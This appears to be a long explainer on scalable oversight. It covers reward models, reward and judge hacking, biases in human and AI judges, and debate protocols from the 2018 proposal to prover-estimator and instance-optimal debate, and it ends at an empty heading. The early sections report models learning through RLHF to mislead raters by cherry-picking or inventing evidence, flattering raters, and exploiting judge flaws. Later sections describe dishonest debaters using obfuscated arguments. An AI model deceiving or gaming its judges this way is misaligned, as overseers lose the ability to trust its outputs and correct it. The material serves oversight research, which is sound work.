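# Debate, market making and recursive information markets as ways to rate AI outputs that humans cannot check

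## Rating an answer the rater cannot check

Debate, market making and recursive information markets are proposed methods for rating an AI system's output when the rater knows less than the system does. Developers use ratings to train language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, so the models learn to produce more of whatever raters mark highly. This works well enough for many tasks, such as making an email friendlier, where the rater can judge the result. But models also write programs, summarise files the rater has never opened and propose lines of research, and a high rating on such work may show only that the answer looked right.

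Researchers call both this problem and the methods meant to solve it scalable oversight. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model writing code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a 2016 paper used the term for the problem of making limited human oversight sufficient for training, but by 2022 it meant supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Hiring more raters helps when attention is scarce, but much less when no rater could do the work. Asking the model to explain itself is not enough either, because people may be unable to tell whether the explanation is valid, as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) points out.

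The judge, in what follows, is whoever gives the final rating, human or model.

### How a rating becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. The model produces an answer, receives a number for it, and shifts towards answers that earn higher numbers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the number comes from people, at one remove. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual sequence. Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is easier than writing an ideal answer themselves. From many such choices developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The standard assumption is that only the difference between two scores matters:

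P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, annotators should pick answer A half the time, and if A leads by two points, they should pick it about 88% of the time. Developers fit the reward model to make the annotators' observed choices as probable as possible. Then they train the language model to raise its expected score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

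Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human annotators with a judge model, mainly because human labels are expensive. The judge can pick the better of two answers, as annotators do, or score answers directly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect that developers may naturally use one generation of model as the judge when training the next, in which case the judge is weaker than the model it rates.

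Either way, the model trains on a rating, which is quality plus some error. Suppose a judge scores a hundred possible answers from 0 to 10. It gets 99 of them exactly right, none of which deserves more than a 9, and gives a 10 to one worthless answer. Its average error is only a tenth of a point, but a model that maximises the score will end up at the worthless answer. Liu and colleagues make the general point that what matters is the reward model's error on the answers that optimisation selects, which can be large even when average accuracy on the original comparisons is good. Training also changes what the model writes, so it may produce kinds of answer that never appeared in the comparisons and on which nobody has tested the reward model. The penalty for drifting limits this but does not correct the reward model's errors.

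Reward hacking means that a trained model raises its reward by exploiting errors in the rating instead of doing the task better. It is called judge hacking when the errors are the judge's. Neither requires the model to intend it. Kenton and colleagues list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that raters tend to over-reward, and training will make a model that sometimes does these things do them more often. The model will not learn to exploit every flaw in its judge, however. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model against several AI judges and found that it first exploited the flaw with the highest product of two rates, which were how often the model already produced the flawed behaviour and how often the judge rewarded it.

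When reviewers are competent but fallible, training on human approval removes the mistakes they notice. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that the remaining mistakes will therefore be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that has good tests, developers can use the check as the reward and don't need a judge. Oversight methods are for the remaining tasks. Kenton and colleagues give the examples of summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values.

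### Three ways a judge can fall short

A rater may lack information that the model has. For example, a model might have information that a journal retracted a study, but cite the study without mentioning the retraction. A rater who has seen only the study can't discover the retraction from the answer, however carefully they read it.

A judge may instead have all the facts but lack the time or skill to work through them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 35 freelancers, who had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), perhaps 15 minutes' reading. Each rater saw the passage, the question, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. The researchers tested the model before and after RLHF, which used a reward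 model that imitated human ratings of such arguments. The share of questions the model answered correctly barely rose, but on questions that both versions got wrong, raters accepted the wrong answer 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% after it. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers by cherry-picking evidence from the passage or making it up. Programmers given ten minutes to judge a piece of code were also misled more often after training, by 18 percentage points. The models were small and the experimenters chose the time limits, so the size of these increases may not carry over to other settings.

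Finally, a judge may reason wrongly in a predictable direction. For example, an AI judge may give the same content a better mark when it has headings and bullet points. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the formatted version, four of the five scored between 0.40 and 0.76. Readability does not seem to explain this preference. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

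People also make predictable errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers questions on surgery, two branches of law, and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, with a warning that its answers were mostly but not always correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Their confidence in the model's answer rose after the research, even when the answer was wrong, though it rose less in those cases, so the research was of some use. One participant reasoned that nothing in the search results had specifically disputed the AI. Participants were right 73 to 74% of the time, while accepting every answer from the model would have made them right 75% of the time. They were lay people facing specialist questions, so lack of skill must account for part of the result.

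Predictable errors need separate treatment because a developer cannot remove them by asking a judge many times and averaging the answers, as it can with random errors. A post from UK AISI, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, makes this distinction and says that a procedure has to ask different questions to get round a systematic error. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse. The comparison may be fair, but Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that human feedback is more biased than "low" implies. A model in training can also learn to exploit a consistent bias more easily than random errors, because doing so is rewarded every time. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) gives the same warning about models trained on the verdicts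 of AI judges.

### The used-car buyer

Information asymmetry means that one side of an exchange knows something relevant to its value that the other does not. The classic case is the market for used cars, which George Akerlof analysed in 1970. Suppose half the cars on offer are sound and half are "lemons" with hidden faults, and only the owners know which are which. A sound car is worth $6,000 to a buyer and a lemon $2,000, so a buyer will pay at most the average, $4,000. If owners of sound cars will not sell for less than $4,500, they withdraw, and only lemons remain. A buyer and seller would both gain from trading a sound car at $5,000, but the trade does not happen because the buyer cannot tell that the car is sound.

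*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes the same problem in AI ratings. The model corresponds to the seller, the rater to the buyer, and the rating to the price. A rater who cannot tell a sound answer from a plausible one gives both about the same rating, so the model gets no extra reward for being right. Owners of good cars respond by leaving the market, whereas a model in training drifts towards whichever kind of answer most easily gets a good rating.

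The rater can read the whole answer before rating it, whereas Akerlof's buyer cannot see the car's hidden fault. This helps only partly, because the answer's worth can depend on something the model knows and has left out, just as a buyer can test-drive a car without learning about a fault in the gearbox. A rating made after reading still reflects only what the rater would prefer given the facts they have.

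### Paying for honesty, and for information

When the truth comes out eventually, there is a way to pay an informed party that makes honesty the best policy. Ask a forecaster for the probability x of some event. Under the log score, the forecaster receives log x if the event happens and log(1 − x) if it does not. Scores are never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Say the forecaster believes the chance is 20%. Using natural logarithms, the expected scores for reporting 20% and for exaggerating to 40% are:

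0.2 × log 0.2 + 0.8 × log 0.8 = −0.50, against 0.2 × log 0.4 + 0.8 × log 0.6 = −0.59

Lowering the report to 10% also gives a worse expected score, −0.54. For any belief p between 0 and 1, the expected score from reporting x is p log x + (1 − p) log(1 − x). Its slope, p/x − (1 − p)/(1 − x), is positive when x is below p and negative when x is above p, so the expected score is highest when the forecaster reports p.

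Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability x and is paid x if the event happens and 1 − x if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% would then do best to report zero.

The log score only works for events that either happen or don't, such as rain tomorrow, so it can't rate the quality of an essay. Economists define the value of information more generally as how much it improves a decision, minus its price.

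The used car in the earlier example is on offer at $5,000 and has an even chance of being a lemon. It is worth $4,000 on average, so an uninformed buyer declines and gains nothing. Suppose a mechanic offers a reliable inspection for $100. Half the time the mechanic finds the car sound, and the buyer gets a $6,000 car for $5,000. The other half of the time the mechanic finds a lemon, and the buyer declines as before. The average gain is $500, so the inspection is worth $400 after the mechanic's fee. A particular report can be worth more or less than that average. A "sound" report turns out to be worth $900 after the fee, while a "lemon" report doesn't change the decision and costs the buyer $100.

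Such a report is hard to sell because the buyer cannot judge it without reading it and has no reason to pay after reading it. This is known as the buyer's inspection paradox. The buyer may also wonder whether the mechanic is any good, and could find out from further information.

### Three proposals

In debate, two models argue against each other before a judge, and training rewards each for winning, in the hope that an opponent will expose what the judge would have missed.

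The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed market making in 2020. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) summarises it as training one model to predict the judge's final opinion while another looks for arguments that would change the prediction.

In a recursive information market, a buyer deciding whether to buy a piece of information can first buy further information about it, such as a check on the mechanic's record. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh offer theorems and a working server for such markets, whereas several research groups have already trained models on debates.

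## AI safety via debate, the 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for tasks that are too hard for a human judge to assess alone. A second model can point out flaws in the first model's answer. Those criticisms may themselves be mistaken, so the first model can respond, and the two continue until the judge can decide.

### The game

1. Both debaters receive the question.
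2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

If the judge picks the first debater with probability p, the debaters' expected rewards are p and 1 − p. These always add up to 1, so one debater can gain only at the other's expense, which makes debate a zero-sum game. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, and the debaters could then earn rewards by supporting each other's lies.

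Both debaters can be copies of one model, which learns by playing against itself as Go programs do. This keeps them equally strong. If one were much stronger, it might tell lies the other could not refute. Human judges are slow, so a reward model trained on their verdicts can judge most debates. After training, the model can answer questions without debating, because training has favoured answers it can defend.

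Neither debater has to lie, because each chooses its own answer, whereas a barrister has to argue for the client. In their experiments, however, Irving and colleagues make one debater argue for a wrong answer to see whether lying can win.

### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who lies will usually lose to one who exposes the lie, and training will push both towards true answers backed by the best available arguments. Only experiments can settle whether the claim holds in a given setting.

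Debate fails when the judge has nothing to check. If only the debaters see a coin land, "heads" and "tails" are equally easy to defend. Debate can also fail because people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already agree with, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat. Or the refutation may be too technical for the judge to follow. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which the debaters narrow their dispute to one inference that the judge can check without knowing what the terms mean, but are unsure whether real people could do this. Finally, an honest debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake, a problem that later versions of debate try to solve.

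Debate also has difficulty with questions that depend on many pieces of weak evidence. If twenty small trials of a drug point in different directions, refuting one of them settles little. "AI safety via debate" suggests that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. This works when the evidence combines in a simple way, such as by addition, but may not work in general.

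*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better at persuasion and deception than they are. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), debate may help judges above some level of ability reach answers they could not have found alone, while debaters facing weaker judges may learn to win by exploiting the judges' biases. The paper offers this threshold as an intuition and leaves open whether people are above it.

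### Why a short exchange can settle a large question

Irving and colleagues give the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice cannot answer that, Bob wins.

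The exchange leaves out almost everything relevant, including the beaches and what Alaska is like in summer. If a debater had five possible statements at each turn, a debate of ten statements could go nearly ten million ways (5^10), and the judge reads only one of them. That one is informative because strong debaters chose it. Alice wanted to win, so she picked the passport as the best objection to Bali. When that objection fails, the judge has reason to think that the others would have failed too. Similarly, an amateur can get a good idea of which of two Go professionals is better by seeing who wins a single game.

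This reasoning requires rules that would be odd in ordinary conversation. If Alice responds to Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should win even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. A debater can win by refuting one of the opponent's points, even if the rest stand. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge should not end it as soon as they feel sure, because in the example they might have felt sure of Bali after two statements and of Alaska after three.

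The debaters also need to be good at predicting which arguments will win. If Alice overlooked a better objection, the judge has learned little about Bali. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a more modest kind of debate, in which the judge decides only after seeing a fully satisfactory case for one answer. This version cannot work when even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any judge. The 2018 proposal is meant to handle such questions, though Bowman thought it still faced unsolved theoretical problems.

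### Halving a calculation

A long calculation illustrates the argument. It starts with 1 and has 1,024 steps, each of which multiplies the previous number by 3 and keeps only the last two digits. The sequence begins 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 43, and the correct final number is 81, but Alice says it is 83. The judge has time to check only one multiplication.

Alice must now say what the number was halfway, after 512 steps, and Bob must say which half contains a mistake. Suppose Alice says 41, which is right. The second half starts from a right number and ends on a wrong one, so it contains a mistake, and Bob picks it. If Alice had given a wrong halfway number, Bob would have picked the first half. Either way, the dispute is now about 512 steps. They repeat this, halving the dispute each time, until one step remains. If Alice's halfway numbers were all correct, that step is the one from 27 to 83. The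 judge works out that 27 × 3 is 81, not 83, so Bob wins.

This took ten halvings, because 2^10 is 1,024. A calculation of a million steps would take twenty. If Alice had said 81 and given correct halfway numbers, Bob would have found no mistake, and Alice would have won.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. Alice says how many primes are below some huge number and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this on smaller and smaller ranges until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

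The outcome depends on whether the judge gets the last check right. If the judge reliably believes that 27 × 3 ends in 83, Alice can win with the wrong answer by giving correct halfway numbers until the dispute reaches that step. A debater can steer the dispute towards this multiplication even if the judge would rarely meet it by chance.

Halving also fails when the steps involve chance. Suppose Alice is asked for a typical run of 1,024 coin tosses and reports all heads. Each toss is plausible by itself, so Bob cannot object to any single step, even though the chance of the whole run is 1 in 2^1,024. The 2018 paper leaves this problem open.

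### What the theorem shows

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as the question gets longer. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the questions that such a judge can settle alone.

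With one helper, the judge can settle the questions in NP, for which every "yes" has a proof short enough to check. For example, finding a solution to a very large sudoku may take an enormous search, but if the helper supplies a completed grid, the judge only has to check it. The helper doesn't need to be honest, because the judge will reject a wrong grid. But if the sudoku has no solution, the helper has no valid grid to supply, and the judge can conclude "no" only by assuming that the helper would have found a solution if there were one.

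Two opponents can do more. If each makes one statement, Alice wins when there is some statement x that the judge will accept whatever reply y Bob makes. Writing q for the question and H for the judge's verdict, this is:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and complexity theorists believe it is larger. It includes perfect play in Go on a board of any size, if the number of moves is limited.

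The halving game shows why the limit is on memory rather than time. A program with 100 bits of memory, counting everything that determines its next step, can be in at most 2^100 states, or about 10^30. If it runs for more steps than that, it must repeat a state and will then loop forever. So any calculation it finishes takes at most 2^100 steps, and 100 halvings are enough to reach a single step. Each halfway state takes 100 bits to write down, so the whole debate is a few pages long. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run all 2^100 steps.

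*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematical idea behind debate, in which all-powerful debaters convince a limited judge, to work from 1981. Irving and colleagues applied this idea to training AI and call the result an analogy.

The theorem assumes that each debater plays optimally, foreseeing every possible reply and making a winning statement whenever one exists. This can take unlimited computing power. In the 100-bit example, Bob has to know the true state of the program halfway through a calculation that would take 40,000 years. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) lists this computing requirement among the challenges for the 2018 theory, along with the noise and cost of human judgement.

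The theorem also does not show that training will lead to optimal play. One worry in the 2018 paper is that both debaters learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while.

The theorem assumes that the judge is a program with limited computing power that never makes a mistake. It also allows a different judge for each problem, whereas a developer has to work with the judges available.

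Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a judge who reasons perfectly but hears only a limited number of turns. The debaters take turns revealing facts. If the answer depends on ten facts, ten turns each are enough to guarantee that the judge reaches the truth, because an honest debater can reveal all ten without help. With fewer turns, the judge can end up far from the truth. For example, suppose that coin tosses set ten switches and the question is whether an odd number of them are on. The judge's odds stay at 50:50 until all ten are known, and a debater who wants the judge to stay uncertain can waste turns on irrelevant facts. The halving game is much shorter because Alice's halfway numbers are claims, which the judge can leave unchecked and Bob can dispute.

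### The pixel experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image, while both debaters saw all of it. According to OpenAI's blog post about the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), each pixel stood in for a point in an argument. One debater claimed the right digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels from the pen stroke, and could not lie about them. After four or six pixels, the judge decided which of the two digits fitted better. A search program, rather than trained models, played the debaters and tried out 10,000 continuations before each move.

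| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater wins, lie not fixed in advance | Honest debater wins, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Fixing the lie in advance made a large difference. Without this rule, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, who could switch between false digits during the game. With the lie fixed, the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies to win an image, but could choose different pixels against each. Most of the successful lies involved 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8, probably because the debaters could not reveal blank pixels. The honest debater therefore could not show a gap where an 8 would have a line.

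The experiment showed that a judge can do much better with evidence chosen by opposing debaters than with random evidence. It did not compare debate with a single adviser choosing the pixels. It is also a poor guide to arguments in words, because its debaters could not make anything up. Researchers have since tested debate with language models, but the digit game is still used as a quick demonstration. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, used a version of it to test a scheme that rewards models for showing a judge no more than the judge needs.

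Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a version with words. Two players see a photograph and argue about whether it shows a cat or a dog, before a judge who cannot see it. They can say anything, but each may reveal the true color of one pixel. If Alice says that a certain spot is green and Bob knows that it isn't, Bob can reveal the spot and win, so if he doesn't, he admits that Alice is right. In informal games the honest player usually won. However, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that a judge can catch a human liar by asking for as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and that this might not work on an AI.

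## Later debate protocols and how little the judge must check

The 2018 theorem assumes that the honest debater has unlimited computing power, but a real debater's power is limited. A dishonest debater can exploit this limit with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can locate. The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, so the judge sees an argument that no specific objection has refuted. Later protocols change the rules so that such arguments no longer win.

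### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments after running debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found no fix for it, but they did fix several other weaknesses. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient, so they added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that has not seen the rest of the debate.

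Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Standard tests quickly show that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. But an honest debater who could reliably tell which claim to attack could use that ability to factor the number, which is far beyond any known method.

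Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this trick. The dishonest arguments about physics were harder to recognise, and there was a general method for making them. The debater picks a sub-claim that would support their answer, and that is probably true if the answer is right but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They then defend that sub-claim with another one chosen in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, they are either defending something true or have several false claims to build on, without knowing which ones are false.

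An honest argument can look much the same to the judge, because it may also have many steps, and a dishonest opponent can insist that one of them is wrong. A judge who checks a few steps will find no errors in the honest argument and few, if any, in the dishonest one. An honest debater cannot always offer a shorter argument. An expert, for example, may know an answer from experience but have no brief way to justify it to a lay person.

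Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw if there were one. This holds if the argument is short, or if its conclusion can be wrong only when many of its steps are wrong.

### Doubly-efficient debate

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make the debater write out the whole argument, down to steps a person could judge. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater and the judge need only modest computing time, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

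Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers questions without revealing how it reaches the answers. A debater's query to the oracle represents a model predicting what a person would say, while a judge's query represents asking a real person, so only the judge's queries take up human time.

One example is a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice, the first debater, has to find the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the results of the rest. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement. If everyone would agree on which studies have one, the protocol is simple. Alice writes out every step. Bob, the second debater, can go through the steps one at a time to find a mistake. He names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

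People often disagree, however, so the full protocol treats each judgement as the answer of a person picked at random. Each step then works as follows:

1. Alice states the probability of a "yes". For example, she might say that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study.
2. Alice and Bob together generate a random number that neither controls, which settles the step. Here it would come out "yes" three times in four.
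3. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he stops the debate.
4. The judge then puts the disputed question to people many times. Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last step gives the answer.

The shared random number also solves the coin-toss problem that the 2018 paper left open. Alice must give each toss a 50% chance of heads, and she no longer chooses the outcome, so she cannot report 1,024 heads in a row. A separate copy of each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol generates the shared number by adding the two and keeping only the part after the decimal point. The result is random as long as at least one copy chose its number at random.

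The table shows how the work grows for a task of T steps, where each question to the judge has length l. K measures how much small changes in people's judgements can affect the final answer. The entries omit constant factors.

| | Everyone gives the same answer | People's answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's time | T log T | K² T log T |
| Judge's time | l log T | K² + l log T |
| Human judgements | a fixed number | K² |

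The honest debater always wins when the answers are identical, and wins at least 60% of the time when they vary. The judge can raise that rate by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict.

The limit on K is called a Lipschitz condition. If the probability of a "yes" changes by at most one percentage point for every question, the probability of the final answer may change by at most K points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two ways of summarising a survey. The average answer hardly changes if a few people change their minds, so K is small, but one person can reverse a result that depends on whether an odd number of people said "yes". Any procedure of T steps meets the condition if K is about T, but the judge then needs more queries than there are steps. The method saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of T.

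The number of human judgements does not grow with the task, but with the paper's constants and K equal to 1, the judge would still have to ask people the disputed question about 20 million times. The constants are there to make the proof work, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones.

The need to write everything out is a more basic limitation. A model that has written a large program would have to document every part of it in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the model's reasoning that a person could judge may be far too long to produce, even when the reasoning itself is short. To avoid writing it all, the debaters would have to split the claim and explore only some of the parts, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

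### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) still have Alice, the prover, split the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each part is to be true instead of looking for the flaw. Alice then has to find a mistake in Bob's estimates.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes".
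2. Alice splits the claim into a few sub-claims. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of them being true or false.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until it is small enough for the judge to settle.

In every round but the last, the protocol compares Bob's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by his new estimates for its parts. In the last round, it compares Bob's probability with the judge's verdict. Alice gains the difference if she named its direction correctly and loses that amount if she named the wrong one. She also receives a small opening reward if her answer matches one drawn at random using Bob's first probability. Bob's reward is always the negative of hers.

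Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows from the standard tests that exactly one of these claims is false, but he does not know which one. He says that exactly one range contains a factor and that all ten are equally likely, so each of Alice's claims has a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent with his opening statement that the number is not prime.

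If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, she is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1. The other time, she loses 0.9. Her average gain is:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice can make a profit only if she can guess better than chance which range contains the factor, so an argument whose flaw she cannot find herself earns her nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that Bob, with not much more computing than Alice, can find probabilities that she cannot tell from the truth. However, the limit on his computing includes a factor of 8 for each sub-claim, or about a billion for ten sub-claims, so Alice has to split each claim into very few parts.

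Bob could use the same tactic against a true claim. Suppose the number is prime, so all ten of Alice's claims are true, but Bob says it isn't and again gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice can show an error of only 0.1 on any one claim, although Bob was completely wrong about the main question. With more ranges, his error on each would be smaller.

The theorem therefore requires the true argument to be stable, which means that if each sub-claim has at most a small probability of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most ρ times as large. For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. For the conclusion to be wrong every time, each supporting study would have to be wrong with probability 10/40, or one in four, so ρ is 4. For Alice's ten ranges,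 a single false claim ruins the argument, so ρ is 10.

If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim correctly, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds of splitting. With ρ equal to 4 and five rounds, this minimum is 1/4,096, while the most she could win in the last round is 1. Detecting such a small reward in training would take very many debates. If her answer is false, Bob can keep her expected reward close to zero whether or not her argument is stable. An unstable argument can therefore make the method reject a true claim, but it does not help a false one. This problem mostly affects mathematical proofs, where every step has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use computer-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and debate the other sub-claims.

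These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so Bob may still fail on a particular one. His best strategy also depends on Alice's, and the paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training. The definition of stability in an early version led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the current authors found and corrected the error.

### How many bits the judge must read

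Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, set aside the debaters' limits and ask how little the judge can get away with reading. Debate Query Complexity, or DQC, is the smallest number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, assuming perfect play by the honest debater. For a yes-or-no question f about an input of n bits, the main theorem is:

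PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

The class on the left is the one in the 2018 theorem, except that it allows the judge some fixed advice for each input length. The later theorem means that if debate can settle a question at all, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so each doubling adds at most a fixed number of bits.

The proof uses cross-examination. It represents the judge's whole calculation as a circuit of logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. In a circuit with 2^20 gates, or about a million, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for that gate's two inputs and its output, making 23 in all.

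If every bit of a million-bit input matters, the judge has to read at least about 20 of them. Someone who reads 20 bits, choosing each based on the values of the earlier ones, can reach only about a million different positions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give 20 as the approximate number for any problem with an input of that size, but the theorem allows a constant multiple of it. For example, if the judge's calculation needs as many gates as the square of the input's length, the proof gives an upper limit of 43 bits.

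A person could read twenty bits almost instantly, but Alice may have to write an enormous transcript. The proof also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it does not deal with obfuscated arguments. The paper leaves open whether such low numbers are possible when the debaters' computing power is limited, and how to count questions about human values.

### The instance-optimal protocol

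In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for debaters with limited computing power. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true or false. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes, and Alice loses if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks a sub-claim at random and they continue with that one. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the last sub-claim.

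If Alice says 40 of 60 studies support her and her conclusion is false, at least ten of the 40 do not really support it. Even if Bob knows nothing about the individual studies, he can pick one of the 40 at random and have at least a one in four chance of choosing a bad one. If she says 50 of 99 studies support her, one bad study is enough to change the result. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so he objects.

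An argument's sensitivity measures how rarely each sub-claim can be wrong if the conclusion is wrong every time. If the lowest possible rate is one time in ρ, the sensitivity is ρ. It is 4 for the 40 studies out of 60, and 100 for an argument with 100 sub-claims that must all be true. Li and colleagues show that this sensitivity, called fractional block sensitivity, is the same as the stability number in prover-estimator debate. Calculating it also shows how often Bob should pick each sub-claim to have at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

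Over d rounds, Bob's chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates would catch Alice with 95% probability. If each claim had 60 parts, a full check would cover 60^5, or about 780 million, final sub-claims.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. It is also "instance-optimal", meaning no other protocol can do much better on any particular argument. Li and colleagues prove that Bob and the judge together need to consult human judgement roughly ρ^d times if they can see only the judgements and not how people arrive at them. Within this model, Barnes and Christiano were right to suspect that no clever method can find a well-hidden flaw.

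If random checks are enough, Alice may not need an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two equally capable models, one of them truthful. They prove that a judge can question a single model instead, provided the result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. If errors in 1% of the procedure's judgements would not change the result, one version of their method needs on the order of a hundred human judgements. The judge and the model must agree on the whole procedure in advance, whereas Alice can decide how to split each claim as she goes. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no single-model method works for every procedure, because one wrong judgement can sometimes change the result. A second debater is still useful for those procedures, because doubly-efficient debate can handle them if everyone would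 give the same judgements.

### What the judge has to get right

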